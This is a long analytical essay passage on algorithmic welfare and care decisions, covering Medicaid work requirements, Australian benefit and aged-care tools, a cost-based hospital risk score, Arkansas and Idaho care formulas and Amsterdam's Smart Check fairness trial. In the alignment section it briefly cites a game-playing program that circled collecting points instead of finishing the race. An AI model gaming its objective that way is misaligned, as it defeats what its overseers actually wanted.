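In July 2025 the US Congress made Medicaid work requirements national in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. By 1 January 2027, states that have expanded Medicaid must apply them to adults aged 19 to 64 covered by the expansion. The federal government can let states that are making a good-faith effort to comply delay until the end of 2028. People must show 80 hours a month of work, training, study or community service. The exemptions include parents of children aged 13 or under, carers of disabled people and people the law calls "medically frail". States must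 check when someone applies and at least every six months afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office expected the requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

People can also qualify by income instead of hours, if they earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A dishwasher on the minimum wage has to work 80 hours to qualify, while a bookkeeper on $40 an hour qualifies after 14.5. This rule is a small part of a large law, but it openly measures a person's contribution by their wage. The hours a woman spends looking after her grandchildren don't count, though she may qualify for an exemption.

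The law probably includes the income route partly because it is easier to automate. Under the act, states must use reliable data they can already get, such as payroll records, before they ask people for documents. Employers report wages to state agencies each quarter, and private companies sell more recent payroll data. States can also search Medicaid claims for diagnoses that suggest someone is medically frail. When these matches succeed, the person keeps her insurance without doing anything, which is an improvement on the Arkansas website.

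The matches will fail most often for people with few records. Quarterly wage reports arrive late, usually show pay and not hours, and miss most self-employed workers. New applicants have no Medicaid claims to prove that they are ill. If a state cannot confirm that people qualify, it must send them a notice and allow 30 days for a reply before ending their coverage or rejecting their application. As in Robodebt, claimants must prove their case when the records are incomplete, but here the law requires it. The act uses averaging in the claimant's favour for seasonal workers, who can meet the income test with their average income over the previous six months.

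### Demerit points in Australia

Australia has automated the enforcement of benefit conditions for longer. Since July 2018, its Targeted Compliance Framework has applied to unemployed people who must look for work, attend appointments or join activities in return for benefits. If someone misses a requirement without a reason that their employment services provider accepts, the system suspends their payment until they make contact again. They also receive a demerit point, the feature Fourcade noted. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether the requirements suit them, they can enter a "penalty zone". The first failure in this zone costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels their benefit, and they must wait four weeks before they can receive it again.

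In 2022 Parliament changed the law to let officials choose whether to cancel a payment, and they were supposed to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers in this way between April 2022 and July 2024, when officials paused such decisions. The last of these cancellations came a year after the Robodebt Royal Commission published its report.

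The 964 people are far fewer than the 433,000 affected by Robodebt, and some might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their cases. But they were living on unemployment benefit, and the system's own records showed that they had already struggled to meet its demands. The framework ranked them by attendance rather than earnings, and it took away their income without the individual judgement that Parliament had required.

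## Care formulas that use past cost as a measure of need

A care formula can give people too little even if it includes no fraud checks or work requirements. Care agencies have to estimate how much help each person needs, which is hard to measure. They have full records of past spending, so designers often use it as a proxy for need. This works badly for people who have had trouble getting care, because the formula treats help they never received as help they did not need.

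### A hospital score that predicted bills

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American hospitals used to find patients with complex health needs. At the hospital studied, patients with high scores could join a programme that offered extra attention from nurses and better-coordinated care. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

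The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

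Suppose Helen and Rosa both have diabetes, heart failure and arthritis. Helen sees two specialists and costs her insurer $14,000 a year. Rosa works shifts, lives an hour from the clinic and skips appointments, so she costs $8,000. A model trained on spending will correctly predict that Rosa will cost less next year too. If a care programme takes people with predicted costs above $12,000, it will offer a nurse to Helen but not to Rosa, who probably needs the help more.

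*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates the size of the effect by replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin are equally ill. This would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper also compares new models trained on the same records to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This smaller increase is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing only what the model predicts.

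Looking for expensive patients would be a coherent objective for a hospital that runs the programme to avoid expensive emergencies, but the hospital should not then describe the score as a measure of health need.

The study only loosely supports the claim that such systems treat productivity as a measure of worth. The Dutch "high allowance, high risk" rule singled out parents because they cost the state more, whereas Rosa is at a disadvantage because she has cost less. Her shifts and her distance from a clinic still put her at a disadvantage, and both problems are common among people on low pay.

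The researchers took their results to the software's maker, which reproduced the bias in data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they found that a label combining predicted cost with predicted health reduced the bias by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the maker's parent company, UnitedHealth, within days of publication. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination by tools like this one. It is unclear how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost.

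### Arkansas: from nurses to fixed hours

In January 2016, Arkansas changed how it allocated home care to disabled people on Medicaid. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Under the new system, answers to a standard assessment placed each person in a "resource utilization group", which determined their hours. Researchers had first developed such groups for nursing homes by recording how much staff time residents with different conditions received. Staff time is a more careful proxy for need than a hospital bill, but it still measures the care people received, which may differ from the care they needed.

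According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state had used the assessment since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. The state began using it to set hours of care when it merged two older programmes into ARChoices. Federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change cut their hours by an average of 43% (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Arkansas Supreme Court). A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours of care a week to about 23, or a little over three hours a day. The average cut for all of the roughly 8,800 recipients was probably smaller, because people with large cuts are the most likely to sue.

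Some of the cuts came from mistakes. In 2018 the journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the software vendor's version of the algorithm had not properly accounted for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The lawsuit brought the errors to light. A nurse who overlooked a client's cerebral palsy would harm one person, who could point out the mistake, but recipients had no way of knowing what the software had done with their answers.

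In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected the claimants. The following May a county judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the department had adopted the algorithm in 2016 without the public notice that state law required, and barred its use until the department had properly made a rule. Nine days later he held the department in contempt for violating that order (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). These rulings concerned how the state had adopted the formula, so Griffen did not have to decide whether the hours were enough to live on.

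A federal Medicaid official ruled out the obvious stopgap of letting nurses set the hours again. In an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, she wrote that her agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A legislative subcommittee then cleared the department's new rules, which kept the algorithm, although two public health committees had recommended rejecting them. Kim Hammer, a chairman of the subcommittee, said as he approved the rules that this was "not the system we want" for disabled Arkansans. The claimants' win on notice had led to public debate about the formula but had not improved it.

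### Idaho: a budget nobody could check

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care. According to a case summary by Midpage (2015), a legal research service, a person's services could not cost more than the budget unless they appealed. The state's formula for the budget started with a constant and added an amount for each relevant characteristic, using weights based on past spending on other participants. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, variables and constant, and many people's budgets fell.

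An invented case shows why they might not have known the reason.

| Part of the formula | Old amount | New amount |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| Needs help with eating | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| Needs supervision at night | $14,000 | $11,000 |
| Annual budget | $43,000 | $35,000 |

This man's budget has dropped by 19%, although he still needs help with eating and someone with him at night. Lowering the formula's constant by itself cuts everyone's budget by $3,000, whatever their condition. The state's notices gave only the new total.

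The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on behalf of participants. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a "trade secret". The court ordered the state to restore services to their earlier level and to disclose how it calculated budgets. It also rejected the state's revised notices, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the notices had left participants unable to challenge a reduction effectively.

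In March 2016 the same court went further than the Arkansas judges when Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial new safeguards. According to the participants' lawyers, the state had discarded about two thirds of its historical records as unusable before it built the formula. Spending records made for paying bills may well be too incomplete to predict what a disabled person will need.

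The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists what participants won. They can copy their own assessment, including the scoring book, and their notices must explain changes better. A written standard based on health and safety also sets out what they must show to get a higher budget. This standard matters most when the formula is wrong about someone, because they can justify an exception without finding a flaw in the mathematics.

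### Australia's tool for aged care at home

On 1 November 2025 Australia began Support at Home, a programme for older people who need help to keep living in their own homes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) describes eight levels of ongoing support, each with a quarterly budget. A human assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, using up to 11 clinically tested questionnaires on topics such as memory and mobility. One algorithm then assigns the support level and another assigns a priority category. The department says the tool follows fixed rules and is not artificial intelligence.

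This tool does not rely on past cost in the way the hospital software did. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. That is a better starting point, but the article points out that each questionnaire has its own error rate, that errors build up when designers combine questionnaires, and that no studies compare the results with the services people later need.

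Assessors cannot change the level of care the tool assigns. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, include instructions that assessors "should not use the override function" to move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example. They may override the result only to recommend short-term help, such as care at the end of life, or a move into a residential home. Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust results, although a Senate inquiry later heard that officials had decided to remove this power before the 2024-25 budget.

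The same papers include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of the trial that supplied the tool's data, covering 22,002 assessments over three months in 2023. The reviewers were asked whether the data could support a classification system that worked alongside human funding decisions. They did not examine whether the system could replace human decision-makers, and they advised running it for a period before it affected anyone's funding. They also noted that assessors had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial. The department has since cited the 22,000 assessments when defending the algorithm, but the review gives little support for removing the override.

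In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had investigated Robodebt nine years earlier, found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules and another on having a body to audit them. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department replied that it had refined the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25.

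The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically right or count how many were wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for a review had risen nearly sixfold. Many more people were evidently unhappy with their results, but the rise doesn't show how many of those results were wrong.

Parliament and the government disagree about the remedy. In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill, against the governing Labor Party's votes, to let assessors overrule the tool, but it has not become law. The department instead lets assessors reopen an assessment and correct their answers, which helps only if the original answers were wrong. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care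 Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law, saying that flawed scores were delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early.

### Disability plans from a computer

Australia is preparing a similar change for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Staff currently draw up a plan for each person. The new system would derive the budget from a structured assessment called I-CAN. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that software would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to change them.

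The official position is less settled. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) lists updated planning rules among the subjects the government intended to consult on that year. In September, Weisenberger's critical article *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) reported that nobody had yet validated the funding algorithm. Without funding plans to examine, it is too early to say whether people will get too little.

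Parliament has passed new laws to slow the scheme's spending, and some people's budgets began to shrink in October 2026 (NDIS, *Changes to support budgets from 1 October*, 2026). The government announced these cuts as its own decision. If the new formula later produces smaller plans, it will be harder to tell whether a person's budget fell because of her assessment or because the government wanted to spend less.

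### The case for formulas

Agencies have good reasons to want a formula. Two nurses who visit the same man may reasonably disagree, one allowing him 30 hours and the other 45, so his care depends on which nurse visited. Nurses may also give more to clients they like, or to families who know how to argue. When funds are limited, a generous assessor's extra hours leave fewer for people she never meets. The Australian department makes this argument, saying that the tool allocates limited money consistently and equitably. The federal officials who rejected nurses' discretion in Arkansas seem to have reasoned similarly.

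Formulas also make budgets predictable, because an agency that knows how many people are in each group can forecast its spending. They may be faster too, which matters when many people are waiting. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

But giving the same answer every time is only fair if the answer is roughly right. Arkansas's software made the same cerebral palsy mistake every time. Grouping people also hides the differences between them. If ten people in a group need anything from 15 to 35 hours of help a week and each gets the average of 25, the budget balances but several of them get less than they need. The argument about favouritism is stronger, though it supports limiting and recording discretion more than abolishing it.

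### When a formula is defensible

Designers should start by choosing need itself as what the formula predicts. If they have to use past spending, they should compare the formula's results with a measure that does not depend on access to care, such as the number of chronic conditions. The hospital software passed every test of how well it predicted cost, so only a comparison of this kind could expose the problem.

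Before relying on the formula, an agency should also run it alongside human decisions, as Taylor Fry advised, and have two assessors see some of the same people. The case for the formula is strong if the assessors disagree with each other as often as they disagree with it. If they agree with each other but not with the formula, it is probably missing something.

After the launch, assessors should be able to raise or lower the result if they write down why. The agency can limit how often they do so and check for favouritism. The written reasons can also help reveal faults in the formula, as fifty overrides that mention dementia would suggest one. Australia lost this information when it barred assessors from changing the level. Recipients can also catch mistakes if they can see their answers and repeat the calculation.

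An agency should keep its estimate of need separate from the amount it can afford. If a woman needs 30 hours of care a week and the state can pay for 24, her notice should give both numbers. Idaho could cut a person's budget by changing a constant in its formula, and the notice would not show whether the state had lowered its estimate of the person's needs or decided to spend less on them. With both numbers in print, voters could see the shortfall and officials would have to defend it.

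## What the public interest could mean as a design goal

Most of the agencies described so far could say they were serving the public. Ministers presented Robodebt as protecting taxpayers' money, Rotterdam wanted to spare claimants needless checks, and Australia's health department says its care tool shares out limited money fairly. "The public interest" can mean several things, and a designer who doesn't choose between them will probably design for whatever is easiest to measure.

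AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue what people really want from it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel points out that a system could follow a person's literal instructions, her intentions, her preferences, her interests or her moral values, and that these can differ. In one of his examples, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, if a benefits office tells its software to find differences between two sets of records, the software may do so without achieving what the office wanted.

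Gabriel draws these distinctions mainly for one person directing one machine, but a benefits system is accountable to taxpayers and claimants who disagree. For groups, he thinks the central challenge is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that training a system on people's average preferences obscures legitimate differences between them.

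### Four readings

| Reading | What the designer counts | What she forbids | Whom she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest spending | Money paid out, recovered and spent on checks | Checks that cost more than they save | The finance ministry |
| Greatest total welfare | The same money, plus claimants' losses and unclaimed benefits | Checks that do more harm than good overall | Economists, and claimants who have been through a check |
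| Respect for entitlements | Wrong refusals and late payments | Withholding money that someone is owed, whatever it saves | Lawyers and tribunals |
| Fair public process | Whatever people have agreed to count | Aims that nobody has debated | Taxpayers and claimants, before anyone fixes the aim |

Defenders of lowest spending as a goal mean that the agency should pay what the law requires at the lowest cost, since an agency that only minimized spending would pay nobody. That already includes part of the third reading. Even then, an agency can save money by making claims so difficult that entitled people give up. The reading still deserves some respect, because many taxpayers are poor too and money lost to fraud can't help anyone else.

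Under the total welfare reading, the designer adds up everyone's gains and losses, as the threshold formula for checks does once it includes harm. Gabriel notes that software built to maximise a number fits moral theories that also maximise something, and that rights are harder to build in. But many small gains can outweigh ruinous losses for a few people. If a policy saves a million taxpayers €1 each and costs 50 families €10,000 each, it still produces a net gain of €500,000.

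Gabriel describes rights as "claims by individuals against collectives that resist aggregation". On this view the 50 families must get what they are owed, and the €1 million is irrelevant. Robodebt fails this test however much it might have saved. But entitlements mostly limit what a designer may do, and don't help her choose between two lawful ways of picking claims to check. They also protect people only as well as the law that grants them does, and Dutch courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years.

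Under the last reading, the decision comes from a fair procedure. Gabriel considers one version, John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing what position in society they will have. Someone who might be either a surgeon or a single mother on benefits would probably accept some checks, since she might be paying for the system. She would be very unlikely to accept a rule that took back €9,600 for a €96 mistake. Gabriel suggests that people choosing this way might insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.

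Voting may not protect claimants, because they are a minority and a majority can vote for harsh treatment, as Dutch MPs did when they pushed for tougher enforcement. Asking claimants what they want isn't enough either, because, as Gabriel notes, people who have had little all their lives may have learned to expect little. A fair process therefore needs public reasons, a hearing for the people affected, and outsiders who can inspect the result. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public also needs ways to challenge decisions collectively, apart from voting and deliberation. Without such tests, "public interest" means little. In Züger's *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (2024), the two professors warn that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label.

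The readings conflict in this invented case. A city flags 1,000 people, 600 of whom have made correct claims, and considers suspending payments while it checks them. Suspension would save €300,000 that the city could not otherwise recover from the other 400. The 600 would wait six weeks for their money and lose €400 each in late fees and borrowing costs, or €240,000 in total. The city should suspend payments if the public interest means the lowest spending, or if it means the highest total welfare, which would rise by €60,000. It should not if the public interest means respecting entitlements, because the 600 are owed their money now. Under the fourth reading, the city would have to present the figures to its residents, including people who have lived through a suspension, and accept that they might choose either option.

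### A presumption against prediction

Some critics would challenge the designer at an earlier stage. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including the American hospital software that predicted costs. They identify seven flaws, most of which also appear in the welfare systems described earlier.

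| Flaw | How it can appear in welfare systems |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Austria predicted who would find work, which is different from whom a course would help |
| The label differs from what matters | A model predicts spending in place of need |
| The training data differ from the people scored | Rotterdam's data included only 52 people under 27 |
| Lives are hard to predict | A German model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed |
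| Adjusting the model leaves the causes of group differences in place | Employers still turn away older applicants |
| A real right to challenge a score uses up the time saved | Austrian advisers would have had to explain scores in appointments that were already short |
| People adapt to the measure | A jobseeker refuses a course because past courses lower her score |

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports concrete or partial evidence of every flaw it describes in all eight systems it examines, which use predictions about people to make decisions about them. It concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them by answering 27 questions. It would demand more of a system that is run by a government, imposes burdens, or can't be avoided. Fraud checks on benefits meet all three conditions.

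This is a presumption, not a ban, which suits the evidence. The eight systems were chosen because they were consequential and well documented, so they may not be typical, and much of the evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar applications. Wang and colleagues also get one example wrong. They write in their summary that a Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, but the risk model had selected only about one in eight of the recognised victims. Deciding what should replace a flawed system is harder. Wang and colleagues propose simpler models, rules based on broad categories, lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and changes that make the help less scarce. For fraud checks, the obvious equivalent of a lottery is random selection.

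Amsterdam's Smart Check falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because it imitated officials' past judgements about which applications needed investigation and did not predict a future event. Their presumption therefore does not strictly apply to Smart Check, though the system had several of the same flaws. They say that models that imitate human judgement inherit all its weaknesses except inconsistency.

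### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening.

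With Smart Check, Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the purpose was to protect vulnerable people from repayment debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The criticism that agencies ignore what claimants lose therefore hardly applies to Smart Check.

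Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model in detail. The model used 15 inputs, including whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, the value of their assets, and how many addresses the city had on file for them. Officials left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

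According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

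### The clients' council rejects the aim

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, about two years after design work had started, officials first presented the model to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and included welfare recipients and their advocates. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

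openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, sets out the council's three objections. Variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model. Processing everyone's personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate, and the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The city was also using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

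Officials removed age and some other variables, then continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the council was never going to support the idea because there was "too much emotion in that group" and its members feared another scandal. That may describe how some members felt, but it isn't a response to the argument about proportion.

A better answer would have been that Smart Check arguably added little intrusion, because caseworkers already read every application and the model used data from the application and the population register. If it had halved the number of people investigated for no reason, entitled applicants would have gained privacy overall. But this answer depends on the model working, and nobody yet knew whether it would. It also does not address the complaint about democratic control, since city councillors learned of the project only in the month the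 pilot was due to start.

openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial to the project, because the council's advice changed the model and its worries foreshadowed the final decision. This is true as far as it goes. The council could influence which variables the model used, but its answer to the question of whether to build it at all had no effect for 20 months. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that everyone on the council had opposed it from the start.

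### Why fairness measures disagree

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

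Whether a model is fair depends on how one measures it. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
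| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share has nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more often wrong.

The cause is a difference in base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which is 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others. In these data, then, officials considered 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending, gives the general relationship. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of wrong claims that the model misses. Then

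false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose Amsterdam had built a model that was right in 65% of its flags and caught half of the problem applications among both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The formula gives a false positive rate of 24% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If two groups have different base rates, no imperfect model can equalise all three quantities. A bad enough model could still be improved on several of them at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little further than the formula does when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

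Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations hurt people, so every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought was more about the model's efficiency than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This was a thoughtful choice, but it protects groups better than individuals. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 137 out of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Among Dutch applicants, those 137 would come from 530 people with nothing to investigate, so each would have a 26% risk of being wrongly flagged. Among non-Dutch applicants, they would come from 403 people, and the risk would be 34%. A non-Dutch woman who filled in her form correctly would still be more likely to face an investigator than a Dutch woman who did the same.

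The choice of fairness measure depends partly on how one understands the public interest. An agency that cares most about spending will watch the false discovery rate, because each mistaken flag wastes an investigator's time. Someone who thinks people with correct claims are owed equal treatment will prefer the false positive rate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that fairness measures conflict because human values do, and that designers should keep several of them in view. Someone must still decide what to do when the measures conflict, and in Amsterdam the project team made that decision.

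None of the four measures can detect a faulty label. If officials had been too quick to decide that foreigners' applications needed investigating, the 60% would be too high and some of the "correct" flags would be mistakes.

### Reweighting, and what the pilot found

The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting its data, which makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less. In an invented example, 50 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating, an overall rate of 55%. Counting each labelled Western case as 1.1 and each labelled non-Western case as about 0.92 gives both groups a weighted total of 55 labelled cases. Counting the unlabelled cases as 0.9 and 1.125 respectively gives both groups a total of 45. This makes the model less likely to use an input merely because it is more common among foreigners.

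In tests, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It did not help groups the city had not tried to correct for, and it increased the gap between full-time parents and people without children. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem, writing that a model that treats migrants and women fairly on average may still mistreat migrant women.

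Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so officials went ahead with a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while city documents give April as the start. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The results were poor. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city investigated more people, but its investigations were barely more likely than before to find a problem.

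The increase in investigations is the easiest part to explain. The model learned from data in which about half the applications needed investigating. If the true share among new applicants was nearer 7% and nothing else had changed, an application with a score of 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to need it, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.93. The city could have made that change in an afternoon, but the change would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

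openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it worked from counts of right and wrong flags, broken down by group. The city produced those counts itself, although it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. On bias, "inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80. A rate 22% higher would mean about 98 women. A gap that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation, at about 3%.

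In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. De Koning had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### Going back to the caseworkers

Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men and Dutch applicants than others, as the model was in the pilot. When the city dropped the possibly biased model, it returned to a process that its own tests had shown to be biased.

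Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. One reason is that a model repeats its mistakes with every applicant, as the Arkansas care software did. That justifies testing software strictly, but it doesn't excuse failing to examine caseworkers' decisions. Van der Vliet was consistent on this point, since the council had always said the existing system discriminated too.

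The four readings hardly conflict on the pilot's results, because the model saved no obvious money, investigated more people and may have treated women unequally, and the pilot went ahead against the clients' advice. They would have conflicted more if Smart Check had cut needless investigations by a third and saved €2.4 million a year. The readings based on spending and welfare would then have supported keeping it, while the entitlement reading would have allowed it only if people with correct claims faced equal risks. It would still have been objectionable under the fourth reading, because the people affected had rejected the aim before anyone tested the model. A council of claimants should not necessarily have a veto, since other residents pay for welfare and may want checks, but officials who overrule a council should answer its arguments publicly.

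### What a designer could do differently

A designer should write down the objective, including what happens when its parts conflict. Amsterdam's four aims were clear, but the city did not settle how many wrong claims it was willing to miss to spare one person a needless investigation. The designer should also name the fairness measure, the groups it covers and the reason for choosing it. If parents had been among those groups, the city would have seen that reweighting made things worse for them.

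Claimants' losses belong in the same calculation as the savings. The city's forecast included people kept out of debt, which Robodebt's forecast did not. The city could also have asked people who were investigated for no reason how long their money was delayed and what they lost as a result, and compared the answers with the forecast savings of €2.4 million.

The people affected should be involved before anyone decides what a system is for. Officials asked the council to comment on a fraud model. If they had asked what was wrong with applying for welfare, they might have heard what van der Vliet and other advocates told reporters: that benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, that claimants had to document every change in their lives, and that the city distrusted them. A model that screens applications does little about any of this. De Zwart suggested searching instead for people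 who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) argues that such technology cannot be just unless citizens' experience is built into its design, use and evaluation.

Consultation also needs a body that lasts. The city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council in December 2023, weeks after the pilot ended, and Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) records the decision to do so. There is no evidence that the two were connected. Under a regulation published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), a new advisory council can include current and former clients, representatives of client organisations and outside experts.

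Pilots should have no consequences for claimants until the model has passed its tests. Amsterdam did this in 2022 and could have continued in 2023 by scoring new applications silently while caseworkers made the decisions. Investigators would also have needed to check some unflagged applications at random. These checks are intrusive, but without them nobody can tell what the model misses. The trial would have had to be larger too. If the model wrongly flags 10% of men, detecting a 22% higher rate among women with reasonable confidence takes about 6,400 applications, four times as many as the pilot covered.

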